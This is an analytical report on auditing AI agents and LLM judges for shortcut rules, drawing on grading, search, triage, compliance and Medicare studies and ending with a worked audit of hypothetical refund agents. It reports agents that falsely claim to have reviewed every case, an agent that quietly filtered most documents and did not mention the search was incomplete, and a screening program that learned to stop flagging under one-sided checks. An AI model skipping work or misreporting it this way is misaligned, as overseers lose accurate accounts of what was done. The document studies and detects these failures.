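The most extreme bunching of scores in these studies occurred in grading Thai bar exam answers. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 LLM judges graded the same 15 essay answers from 0 to 10, in half-point steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave nine answers a 3.5 and the other six a 7.5. On a larger set of 150 answers, it used other scores only a few times.

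The researchers describe the model's use of two scores as collapsing the scale to pass or fail. The model's written justifications were coherent legal analyses, which suggests that it had engaged with the answers. It also can't have been following a rule that gave every answer the same score. But its scores correlated with those of the three examiners at only 0.29 to 0.49, and with 15 answers, correlations of that size could arise by chance. The model could therefore still have been following a rule based on one feature, such as giving long answers 7.5. An auditor could try to recover such a rule from the 150 scores, then add or remove a decisive legal argument in a few answers and see whether the score changes.

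Score compression is a milder form of bunching. On the Brazilian essays, Sunkavalli found that the judges averaged 62 points above the human mark for the weakest fifth and 216 points below it for the strongest. A judge that gave every essay a middling score would show this pattern more strongly. Chance can also produce the pattern, because the top fifth includes some essays that the human marker happened to overrate, and a second human would probably score those lower too.

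Four sets of English essays had two human raters each, so Sunkavalli could remove this effect by sorting the essays by one rater's scores and comparing the judges with the other rater. Compression remained in two sets, was absent in a third and reversed in the fourth. A fixed habit of giving middling scores would have compressed all four, so the judges must have been responding to something in the essays or the scoring guides.

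Scores can also bunch within one essay. The Brazilian exam has five sub-scores, for skills such as grammar and argument, and a grader's overall impression may influence all of them. After removing the overlap that essay quality would explain, Sunkavalli found a median correlation of 0.31 between sub-scores for six cheaper models. Asking for each sub-score in a separate call reduced it to 0.16. This test was exploratory, and trained humans show the same effect. The comparison that best matched humans and models found no credible sign that the effect was worse in models.

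If one overall impression of an essay influences all its sub-scores, that is a bias rather than a blanket rule, because the impression comes from the essay. Scoring each criterion in a separate call can still help an auditor spot an agent that makes one judgment and copies it into every box on a form. The auditor should also compare the sub-scores with human ones, because weak correlation among the agent's sub-scores doesn't prove that it judged each criterion. Random numbers would correlate even less.

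### Noticing an error and passing the work anyway

On the same 150 bar-exam answers, GPT-5.4 Mini gave the highest average score of any judge, 6.39, while the other judges averaged between 4.6 and 5.1. Its justifications consistently described the candidate's reasoning as wrong or incomplete, but it still gave a high mark because the final conclusion was right.

The model had identified the flaws, which rules out the simplest kind of inability, a failure to notice them. However, a judge that looks only at the conclusion is not applying a blanket rule in the strict sense. The official grading rules count both the conclusion and the reasoning, so the judge still uses one of the decisive facts, like a refund agent that checks for receipts but ignores dates.

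Akarajaradwong and colleagues also describe GPT-5.4 Mini's scores as uniformly high regardless of the answer, which would be closer to a constant rule. Reversing an answer's conclusion while leaving its reasoning unchanged would help decide between the two descriptions. The score should drop sharply if the judge relies on the conclusion, and stay high if it gives every answer a high score.

The exam also shows how an answer key can mislead an auditor. Three of the 15 answers reached the right conclusion without citing the section of law that decided the question. The grading rules don't cover this situation, so one examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 out of 10, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. Of the 26 models, 22 gave scores in or near the higher range. An auditor should not plant cases like these, because a judge could fail the test by reading the rules the way a qualified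 examiner does.

Mathematics leaves less room for such disputes. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, collected 224 answers by high-school students to 14 exam problems and gave four models a step-by-step marking scheme. A second human marker, checking 50 of the answers, gave exactly the same score 82% of the time and was never off by two points or more. The models did much worse:

| Judge | Exactly the expert's score | Off by two points or more |
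|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% |

The team examined the 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two points. In 26, the main problem was how it penalized errors, and it often gave partial credit for logic that wasn't there. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the argument. It misinterpreted the remaining 18 because of non-standard formatting or skipped steps.

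Many of these errors are scores that are too high, but the evidence points more to weak ability than to a lenient threshold. Telling Gemini 3 Pro to verify the solution before scoring it raised the share of large errors from 28.7% to 34.8%. Rewriting 72 badly graded answers in a standard format left 88.9% of the grades off by at least two points. By contrast, GPT-5.6 Luna's unsupported occupation labels disappeared after a one-line reminder. To test for leniency, an auditor could show the judge only the faulty step and ask whether it follows from the previous one. If the judge marks the step as invalid but still gives the full answer a high score, it can detect the gap in isolation but either doesn't penalize it or loses track of it in the longer text.

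All four judges did better on solutions that language models had written to imitate students. Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two points on 12.8% of these, less than half its rate on real answers. If the auditor has a language model write the planted cases, they may likewise be easier to judge than the real ones, so an honest agent's detection rate will look too high. Its later misses on real cases could then look like skipped work.

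### High agreement and stable verdicts

The largest of these studies, *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models, including several released in 2026. The 34 to 41 point gap between raw agreement and kappa mentioned earlier comes from MT-Bench, where a judge picks the better of two replies or declares a tie. A judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench had a kappa of about 0.48.

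The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it. If the three possible verdicts were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 85% agreement would give

κ = (0.85 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) ≈ 0.78

The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. The raw figure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them, so rarely declaring ties lowers a judge's kappa considerably without affecting its raw figure. All 21 kappas lay between 0.38 and 0.51, which is far too high for a constant rule, so an auditor would be wrong to read the gap as a sign of rubber-stamping.

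Kappa can also be zero for a good judge. RewardBench, another of the benchmarks, lists the better reply first in every pair. A judge that always chose the first reply would score 100%. For any judge that sometimes chose the second, kappa would be 0, because its agreement with the labels would equal the agreement expected by chance. The researchers therefore randomized the order of the replies, and the kappas were between 0.62 and 0.90.

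The study's most relevant result for one-feature rules is that a judge can be highly repeatable while favoring replies in one position. Qwen 3 8B had a repeatability of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but when it saw each pair in both orders, it chose the reply in its favored position about 69% of the time. Leaving ties aside, it therefore chose the same position in both orders for at least 38% of pairs, contradicting itself about which reply was better. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and chose its favored position 62.5% of the time. Of the 16 judges tested both ways, only these two combined repeatability above 0.95 with a position bias this large.

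Neither judge chose by position alone, since both had kappas above 0.6 on the shuffled RewardBench pairs. Position decided only some of the comparisons, perhaps mostly the hard ones. On JudgeBench, whose questions are harder, Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict 25.3% of the time when the replies were swapped, compared with 7.7% on MT-Bench. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 12.7% to 38%. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on the harder benchmark. This pattern would make sense if weaker judges fall back on position when they can't tell which reply is better. An auditor could test this by making one reply in each affected pair obviously worse. A judge that had used position only because it couldn't tell which reply was better should then choose correctly in both orders.

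The correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between the replies was about 0.01 or less for all 21 models. This is evidence against a rule of preferring the longer reply, at least under the one set of instructions the researchers used. They also switched off built-in reasoning in several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so those models may behave differently in normal use.

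### When query words decide the label

The clearest tests of a one-feature rule come from search, where a judge must decide whether a passage answers a query. Alaofi and colleagues noticed that passages models wrongly called relevant often contained the query's words. To test whether those words caused the errors, they generated passages of 100 random words and inserted the query somewhere in the middle of each.

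With the shortest prompt, GPT-4 labelled about 26% of the random-text passages containing the query "perfectly relevant", the highest of four grades. It made fewer such errors with longer prompts, and GPT-4o largely avoided them on random text. When the researchers inserted the query into real but irrelevant passages, GPT-4 mislabelled more of them, but most of the wrong labels were only "related", the second-lowest grade.

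An explicit claim misled the models less than query words did. When the random text began with a claim that the passage contained the exact answer, all the larger models except Command-R+ gave it the lowest grade every time. Those models evidently didn't grade a passage by what it said about itself, so the query words had an effect of their own.

GPT-4's 26% is a bias, since the same query in similar nonsense usually didn't earn the top grade. The experiment also has no matching edit that should raise the label, so it can't show how much more the models respond to an answer than to a keyword. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, supplied one. They took passages that both people and the model had labelled irrelevant and added a single sentence at the start, in three versions. For the query "do goldfish grow", these were:

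- an answer that avoids the query's words, saying that these orange cyprinids keep getting bigger throughout their lives;
- a sentence that contains the words "goldfish" and "grow" but only presents them as an example of word grouping;
- the query itself.

Only the answer should raise the label, so it works like a decisive edit, while the other two work like harmless edits that vary a suspected shortcut.

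The four models tested, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, differed widely. Qwen-3-8B mostly kept the lowest label when the added sentence merely contained the query's words. Gemma-3-4B gave that sentence about as much credit as a real answer, so its net flip rate on these two versions would be close to zero. When the researchers added the query itself, Gemma rated most irrelevant passages perfectly relevant, while Qwen and Mistral-7B were fairly robust.

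Gemma's results are the closest in any of these studies to a one-feature rule, but they don't prove one. On ordinary passages, its yes-or-no labels had a kappa of 0.16 to 0.25 with human labels. This agreement might mean Gemma also used the content, or only that relevant passages tend to contain the query's words. An auditor can test this by choosing real passages where the words and the content conflict, such as a good answer in different words and a useless page full of the query's words. If Gemma's labels followed the words every time, that would be strong evidence of a one-feature rule. An auditor can't rely on the confidence of such small models to spot wrong labels, since all four were nearly as confident in their wrong labels as in their right ones.

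## Evidence from triage, claims and screening

In emergency triage, which sorts patients by how urgently they need care, one kind of error is more serious than the other, whereas failing a good essay is about as bad as passing a bad one. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that undertriage (rating a patient as less urgent than they are) can delay life-saving treatment, while overtriage mainly leads to unneeded care. An agent that sent every patient to the emergency department without reading anything could therefore look prudent.

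### When one answer for everyone is the right policy

Suppose 100 patients write to a hospital and 10 of them have emergencies. A needless visit carries a penalty of 1 and a missed emergency a penalty of k. If an agent reads every message and errs as often as Agent C, it catches nine of the emergencies and sends nine other patients in needlessly.

| Policy | k = 20, room for everyone | k = 100, room for everyone | k = 100, room for 40 |
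|---|---|---|---|
| Send everyone | 90 | 90 | 636 |
| Read, then send those who seem urgent | 29 | 109 | 109 |
| Send nobody | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the middle column, sending everyone is the cheapest policy. Let p be the share of patients who are emergencies, h the share of emergencies that the reader catches, and f the share of other patients that it sends needlessly. If there is room for everyone, sending them all costs less than reading when

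k > (1 − p)(1 − f) / (p(1 − h))

Here the threshold is 81. It rises as emergencies get rarer or the reader gets better.

The last column shows when the same policy defeats the purpose of triage. If every patient has the same priority and the hospital can see only 40, taking them in order of arrival leaves six of the ten emergencies unseen on average.

Even when sending everyone is the cheapest policy, the hospital should choose it openly, and would then not need an agent to read the messages.

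In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested six current models on 50 short case descriptions, half of which were emergencies. They calculated that sending every patient to the emergency department would have been right 50% of the time. It would have missed no emergencies, but the other 25 patients would have gone needlessly. The models were right 89% of the time across three levels of urgency. Each kept at least 96% of the non-emergencies out of the emergency department, so none was sending everyone there by default. Each of the ten conditions appeared in both urgent and milder versions, so a rule based on the name of the condition would have failed too.

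Claude Opus 4.8 recognized 93.3% of the emergencies and sent nobody needlessly. By the formula, sending every patient would be better than relying on the model's judgment if a missed emergency did more harm than 15 needless visits. If only 5% of patients were emergencies, the threshold would be 285 needless visits.

### Where the patients end up

Many hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1, for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment, to level 5, for those who should need no tests or procedures. To check whether a model defaults to one level, an auditor needs its accuracy at each level and the share of patients it assigns to each.

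*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) tested two triage tools, a prompted language model and the same model with added rules, on 10,030 emergency visits from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic, 2026) provides a human comparison, in which nurses and physicians independently rated 1,505 children. The table gives accuracy at each triage level, measured against the recorded levels for the tools and against the physicians' ratings for the nurses. The last two columns are calculated from the published results.

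| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Share put in commonest level | That level's share in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 33% | 83% | 34% | 0% | 0% | 73% (level 2) | 49% |
| Model with added rules | 15% | 44% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 44% (level 3) | 39% |
| Nurses | no cases | 37% | 35% | 84% | 51% | 58% (level 4) | 23% |

The zeros mean little, since only 43 of the 10,030 visits belonged in levels 4 and 5. But the prompted model put about 7,300 patients in level 2, including roughly two-thirds of those who belonged in level 1 and a similar share of those who belonged in level 3. Its accuracy was 57.5%, not much better than the 48.6% from putting everyone in level 2, and its kappa works out at about 0.24.

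This is a strong pull towards one level, but not a constant rule. The model gave level 1 to 33% of the patients who belonged there and only 7% of those who belonged in level 2. It also identified danger in some of the patients it underrated. One vignette with a recorded level of 1 described a patient with a fever, a headache and a stiff neck. In all 20 runs, the model named meningitis but assigned level 2. It had evidently processed the details of the case, so a high threshold for level 1 is the likelier explanation.

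The tool with added rules spread its decisions more evenly and was less accurate, at 42.8%. It gave each of 40 vignettes the same level in all 20 runs, whereas the more accurate tool gave its usual level 85% of the time.

A crowded level does not necessarily mean that work was skipped. The nurses saw every child in person, yet they put 58% of the children in level 4, two and a half times the physicians' share. Their ratings still followed severity, since they gave level 5 to half of the children who belonged there and to none who belonged in level 2. The reference levels can also be wrong. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (2026) cautions that the levels in MIMIC are nurses' initial assessments and prone to mistakes.

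Ramaswamy and colleagues found a similar pull towards the middle in ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool. They used four levels, from staying at home to going to the emergency department. On vignettes with a single correct level, the accuracy was:

| Correct advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Stay at home | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department | 48% |

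The published counts imply that 75–84% of the answers fell in the two middle levels, where 60% belonged. The researchers call this central-tendency bias. However, the 48% for emergencies comes from only two scenarios. The tool undertriaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and a diabetic emergency in 5 of 32. In a further test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, it undertriaged in none of 128 responses, so it was not giving every case a middling answer.

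When both the emergency department and a visit within 24–48 hours were acceptable, the tool recommended the less urgent option 72.7% of the time. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that an agent's default will be the cautious one.

A model's setup can change how strongly it favors the middle of the scale. *ALLMTS* (2026) re-ran two earlier triage methods on GPT-5.2 with 50 scenarios. Both leaned towards overtriage and the middle, with accuracies of 70% and 58%. The paper attributes this to their reliance on the model's own knowledge instead of external rules. Its own system reached 98% with the same model, so the bias was not a fixed limit of GPT-5.2. Rules don't always help, as the less accurate of Heerschap and colleagues' two tools shows.

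### A lean towards discharge

The nearest thing to a constant rule in these triage studies comes from a hospital in Thessaloniki. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, gave seven models the records of 39,375 emergency patients and asked, among other things, whether each patient needed admission. These are approximate results for three of them:

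| Model | Admitted patients it would admit | Other patients it would send home | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 76% | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 | 79% | 57% | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 Instant | under 25% | 85% | under 0.10 |

GPT-5 Instant sent most patients home and barely distinguished those the doctors had admitted from the rest. A lenient or strict threshold can't explain a J this low. The model may have been unable to judge the cases from short notes, some of which lacked vital signs, or it may have stopped basing its decisions on them. The other models did better with the same information, which suggests the notes alone weren't the cause.

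The prompt specified an Excel-compatible format, which suggests that the models received many patients at a time. Nedos and colleagues don't report the batch size or break the results down by position. If a model had read the first patients in each batch and used a default for the rest, as D does, these averages would not reveal it. Comparing batches with single cases, as Hida and colleagues did for literature screening, would be a first check for this.

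### What happens when the facts change

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested each of their 60 vignettes in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, 13.3% of recommendations shifted when family or friends had played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% when they had not. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the study was too small to rule one out. Its results are consistent with anything from 8 percentage points less undertriage for Black patients than for white patients to 14 points more.

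Clinical facts had a much larger effect. When the vignettes for patients who could stay at home included test results and vital signs, overtriage fell from 95.3% to 34.4%. This drop is strong evidence against a blanket rule for these patients, although the added facts didn't help with emergencies.

One of the tool's safeguards behaved more like a one-feature rule. For a patient who reported suicidal thoughts, a banner offering a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette had no test results, and in none of the 16 when it included normal ones. Normal blood tests didn't make the patient any safer, so adding them should not have affected the banner, but the flip rate was 100%. This result comes from only one scenario. In a set of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared for only four, and the researchers could not explain the pattern by severity.

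Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, come closest to finding a one-feature rule in triage. They had six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate a patient's urgency at five points in a conversation with a nurse. The first rating came after four turns, once the patient had stated the chief complaint (the main reason for the visit).

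When the models saw the full written record, they agreed with the reference levels at a kappa of 0.59 to 0.70, weighted to penalize large errors more. Agreement was lower when they worked from the conversation, and giving them more of it didn't reliably help. Deleting the chief complaint changed the agreement at every later point, while deleting the first half of what followed made almost no difference. Most of the models' ratings were level 2 or 3. On 50 of the conversations, three clinicians who could choose when to decide tended to wait for later turns and scored between 0.89 and 0.94, compared with 0.295 for the best model.

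These models may have been deciding mainly by the chief complaint, but that wouldn't strictly be a blanket rule, because the complaint is one of the decisive facts in triage. The deletion tests also measured agreement with the reference, which can hide changes in individual answers. The later turns did affect the four open models. The typical probability they gave to the correct level fell by a factor of two to six as the conversation went on, which looks more like an inability to use the evidence than a decision to ignore it.

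An auditor could test this more directly by keeping the chief complaint and changing one later fact. For example, lowering an adult's oxygen reading from 97% to 88% should move an otherwise stable level 3 patient to level 2. If the rating never changed after edits like this, that would be much stronger evidence that the agent was using a one-feature rule.

Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues*, seem to have found the opposite. Adding a conversation to the patient's record reduced GPT-5.2's undertriage by 79.7% across 1,000 cases. However, the conversations were written by another model, which was given the correct triage level and instructions on how patients at each level behave. Level 1 patients might be barely responsive, and level 5 patients mostly wanted reassurance. A model could have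 scored well using only the patient's manner, so the test can't distinguish case-by-case judgment from a rule based on that one feature.

### Deciding when the evidence is missing

In compliance screening, where a lender checks customers against official records, an automated pipeline should sometimes leave a case undecided. CACE-Bench, introduced in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026), simulates a stream of 23,000 credit-compliance cases in seven Latin American jurisdictions. In 3,582 of them, at least one source needed for a conclusion did not respond, so the case should have gone to a person. A pipeline with no way to detect missing sources decided 55.1% of these cases anyway. Adding a recovery layer reduced this to 6.5%.

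Neither number measures a language model, because the simulation didn't contain one. The recovery layer is a parametric model, meaning that Akhtyamov set its success rates in advance. It detects each first-pass error with probability 0.85 and corrects a detected error with probability 0.92, which should leave

1 − 0.85 × 0.92 ≈ 22%

of the errors. False positives did fall to 22% of their original level, from 22.5% to 5.0%. Silent decisions fell further, but that result also depends on the simulation's settings. Akhtyamov accordingly says that the run shows where the failure concentrates and not how well a real system would repair it. The pipeline's failure was also an inability by design, since it had no way to notice the missing sources.

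The measure itself is useful because an auditor can apply it to a real agent by planting cases with missing evidence, such as refund requests for undamaged items with no return date. Lin and colleagues' agents, which did use language models, often failed this kind of test.

Another of Akhtyamov's simulations shows how one-sided checking can produce a default. A screening program adapted to a change in the rules by proposing edits to itself. Analysts reviewed every case it flagged but only 5% of those it cleared, so they saw nearly all of its false alarms and few of its misses. When the program could adopt any edit that reduced the visible errors, it often learned to stop flagging. In one setting, it ended up missing an average of 79.7% of the cases it should have flagged over ten runs, and 98.7% in the worst run. Its false-alarm rate was only 2.0%. Testing each edit against fully labeled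 past cases prevented this.

Some of those runs ended with a rule that cleared almost everything. But a simple search procedure chose the edits, so the result shows that the incentive can lead to such a rule, without showing how a language model would respond to it.

The same could happen in security-alert triage if a team investigates every alert its agent escalates but rarely checks the ones it dismisses. In content moderation, the pressure could be towards approving posts or towards removing them, depending on whether wrongly removed posts or wrongly approved ones lead to more complaints. Both are suspicions based on the incentives. Xie and Alanwar's harm ratings of social-media comments showed interference between cases, not a blanket rule.

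### Insurance claims and Medicare

The best-documented precedent for bulk decisions comes from human reviewers. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours.

In January 2026, Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people, began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states. Patients there need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, and private companies use AI to help review the requests. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that the companies' pay depends on requests that don't result in a paid claim. This gives them an incentive to deny requests, much as Bottman and Oblomkov's models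 had an incentive to give the verdict that nobody checked.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, built in two safeguards: a human clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. Federal officials say advance approval can reduce fraud and contain costs, while doctors and patients have described the trial as "horrendous" (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). In Texas, about 62% of requests are approved on first submission and 84% after physician review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*.

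If both percentages cover the same requests, the Texas reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests (58%) that had not passed at first, so they can't have been denying everything that reached them. The figures don't show how anyone assessed the remaining 16% of all requests, and they cover only one of the six states.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records of the program. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) describes the first 1,000 or so pages as evidence of widespread delays and denials, and of reports that patients were harmed. EFF published over 800 more pages in October, announced in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026). Hanson reports that the newer pages include letters in which CMS questioned four of the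 six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials.

None of these problems shows whether a clinician assessed each request. An unusual pattern of denials could come from a blanket rule, a strict threshold or a run of weak requests. A backlog is, if anything, slight evidence against bulk denial, since rejecting requests unread takes almost no time. The rule that a clinician must review every denial doesn't prove that each request was assessed either. Cigna's doctors also signed off on its denials, and EFF points to research showing that AI recommendations often influence the people who review them.

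We don't have review times for WISeR like those for Cigna, so the idea that its companies apply a blanket rule remains a suspicion, based mainly on how they earn their money. CMS could test it by requiring each company to log which documents the clinician opened before each denial and how long the review took, and by planting requests that clearly deserve approval.

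## Reaching a verdict: a worked audit of four agents

Logs and planted requests would tell CMS a good deal about its contractors, and they are also where the retailer should start. Neither is enough alone, because each kind of blanket rule gets past at least one check. These are the results for the four refund agents:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 71% | 90% | 89.5% |
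| Kappa | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Share of requests refused | 0% | 20% | 22% | 4.5% |
| Flips after 40 decisive edits | 0 | 0 | 34 | 10 |
| Flips after 40 harmless edits | 0 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Decisions unchanged in a repeat run | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Requests opened | 0% | 0% | 100% | 30% |

(D's flips assume that it makes a few mistakes on the requests it reads. Its other figures assume none.)

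Only the decisive flips and the share of requests opened put C well ahead of all the others.

| Check | Exposes | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of decisions | A, D | B |
| Run record | A, B, D | An agent that opens every file and ignores the contents |
| Planted cases of every type in each quarter | A, B, D | An agent that recognizes planted cases |
| Decisive and harmless edits | A, B, D | An agent that ignores only the facts nobody edited |
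| Repeat run in the same order | None | A, B, D |
| Shuffled order | D | A, B |
| One case per call | D, sometimes A | B |

### The order of the checks

Checking the spread of decisions takes almost no work, because the decisions already exist. Finding that an agent approved every request only raises a suspicion, since every request in the folder might deserve approval. The next step is to check the run record, using a short program to count the requests that reached the model.

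The audit of A and B can stop there, because neither agent ever received the receipts, dates or fault reports, yet both reported reviewing every request. The record is also enough to find against D on every request after request 60.

C passes both checks, but so would a version of B that opened all 200 files and then decided by price. The 16 planted cases distinguish the two, since C gets about 14 right and B gets 8. The auditor should put the planted cases in the folder before the first run, because adding them later requires another run.

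Edited copies and shuffles take the most work. Two copies of each of 40 requests require ten more runs, and someone has to check every copy for contradictions. The auditor should save these tests for agents whose verdict is still unclear after the planted cases.

### When answers or records are missing

An auditor who doesn't have an answer key can still plant and edit cases if there is a written policy, because the policy determines the right answer to a case the auditor invents. This is harder for essays or search results, where even experts disagree about the right answer.

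*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) shows that disagreement between judges can sometimes be enough to prove that at least one falls below a chosen standard. Suppose the retailer wants an agent to get at least 80% of good requests and 80% of bad ones right, and knows only that A refused nothing and C refused 44. If the folder contains any bad requests, A caught none of them and fails. If it contains none, all 44 of C's refusals are wrong, so C approved only 78% of the good requests and fails. At least one of them is therefore below the standard, whatever the right answers are.

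This method can't identify which agent failed, and agreement proves nothing, since two copies of A would agree perfectly. It can also miss a bad agent. At a standard of 80%, the refusal counts for C and D don't reveal a failure, because both agents could meet that standard if the folder held about eight bad requests.

An auditor can also run a sample of the cases one at a time and compare the decisions with those from the batch. Hida and colleagues recommend doing this before adopting batching for a literature review, and Xie and Alanwar recommend reporting the agreement whenever a model judges items in batches. Neither comparison needs an answer key.

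Reading the agent's report more carefully can't make up for a missing run record. Shin gave nine people the text from 29 pairs of sessions without the tool logs. The agent had followed the required procedure in 15 of the items, and the majority recognized none of them. The best of six language models classified 60% of the items correctly. Without a run record, the auditor should rely on planted and edited cases, and insist on a log for the next batch.

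### An ambiguous result

Suppose a fifth agent, E, opens all 200 requests but refuses only 15. It flips on 13 of the 40 decisive edits and 1 of the 40 harmless ones, a net flip rate of 30%. E isn't applying one constant rule to the whole folder, but at least three explanations remain.

E may be lenient. The lenient agent described earlier, which refuses 12 of the 30 bad requests, would have a net flip rate between 16% and 39%, depending on how many of its mistakes recur. E may also apply the policy poorly, like the judges of scientific claims that scored about 26%. Or it may read only part of the material. An agent as good as C would also score 30% if it properly read three-eighths of the requests and approved the rest.

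An agent can open every file without reading all of the lines. In 17.8% of the runs where Smyth and colleagues' agents touched every file, the agents read less than half of the lines. The auditor should therefore check whether the model received the lines with the decisive facts. The auditor can also easily sort E's 13 flips by position and by type of fact. If they all come from the front of the folder, E probably stopped reading partway through. If they all follow changes to the receipt, E may never look at dates.

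If that doesn't settle the matter, the auditor can run three more tests:

| Explanation | One request per call | Larger edits, in the batch | Probability of approval for the good and bad versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient threshold | Net flip rate stays near 30% | Rises sharply | Almost always lower for the bad version |
| Weak ability | Stays near 30% | Rises less, if at all | Often in the wrong order |
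| Partial reading | Rises towards 80% | Stays near 30% | Differs only for requests that E read |

A larger edit might move a return to day 300 instead of day 45. This test can mislead, because a weak agent may also find the extreme case easier. The probabilities separate leniency from weakness better. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* applies the same idea to pairs of questions about whether to use a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one. The paper explains that a permissive model may say yes to both but still give yes a higher probability for the dry room, whereas a model that ignores the room's condition gives yes the same probability for both.

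Balanced accuracy can't show this distinction. In the same paper's test of when to call a tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, although gemma rarely called the tool and Phi called it on most examples.

The auditor should also reverse the question and ask whether the retailer should refuse the request. Four of the 16 models that the researchers tested with reversed wording had seemed reluctant to act mainly because they preferred the word "No". A stronger prompt, such as "refuse if any condition fails, even by one day", can also help show whether E is lenient or weak. A lenient E should then refuse many more bad requests and hardly any more good ones, while a weak E is likely to refuse more of both.

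In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) similarly compared small and large jobs using three current agents. The agents had to find every document in a collection that met some condition, such as every claim contradicted by its accompanying passage. On samples of 100 documents, they averaged 93–94% on F1, which combines the share of correct documents an agent finds with the share of its selections that are correct. On large collections, the best agent averaged 64.4%. The small-sample scores are somewhat inflated because half of the documents in the samples were correct answers, compared with about 5% in the collections.

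The share of correct documents found doesn't depend on that mix, and it fell too. GPT-6.1 Sol found 80% of the correct documents when searching a tenth of each collection and 48% when searching all of it. For GPT-6 Astra, the share fell from 84% to 53%. In one run, GPT-6.1 Sol printed 295 documents, wrote filtering rules based on cues such as negations and dates, and applied them to all 290,956. About 99% of the documents never reached the model. In 184 of 200 runs with the two GPT models, the final message didn't mention that the search was incomplete.

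This closely resembles B's script, and inability to judge a document explains little of it. But the filters searched the documents' words and found many correct answers that the model never read. The decisions therefore depended partly on the decisive facts, so the filters were crude rules but not blanket ones. The task also asked for a list of matches rather than a decision on each document.

If E's net flip rate rises towards 80% when it sees one request at a time, the auditor has to go back to the run record and check whether the return dates reached E during the batch. If they didn't, E approved those requests without the facts. If they did, E may have lost track of the dates, and its claim to have reviewed everything could be true.

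### How many flagged runs are innocent

Even a good check produces many false alarms when blanket rules are rare. Suppose that 5% of runs use one, and that a check catches 90% of those runs but also flags 5% of the rest. Out of 2,000 runs, it would flag 90 that used a blanket rule and 95 that didn't, so about half of the flags would be false alarms.

Let π be the share of runs that use a blanket rule, s the share of those that the check catches, and f its false-alarm rate. Then

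innocent share of flagged runs = f(1 − π) / [f(1 − π) + sπ]

A second check with the same error rates helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first check's. The runs flagged by both checks would then include, on average, 4.05 of the guilty runs and only 0.24 of the innocent ones.

| Share of runs using a blanket rule | Innocent share after one check | Innocent share when both checks agree |
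|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 23% |
| 5% | 51% | 6% |
| 35.9% | 9% | under 1% |

Nobody has measured the true rate for batches of decisions, so the last row uses the share of all runs in which Smyth and colleagues' agents falsely claimed a complete review. That share may be far too high for refund requests.

The improvement depends on the two checks being independent. The share of approvals and the longest run of approvals are a poor pair, because an honest agent with an unusually good batch will look suspicious on both. If the second check also flags half of the honest runs that the first one flagged, then at a 5% base rate, 37% of the runs flagged by both are honest, not 6%. The run record and the planted cases are a better pair, because a faulty log can make an honest agent look as if it skipped files but won't make it approve a bad planted request.

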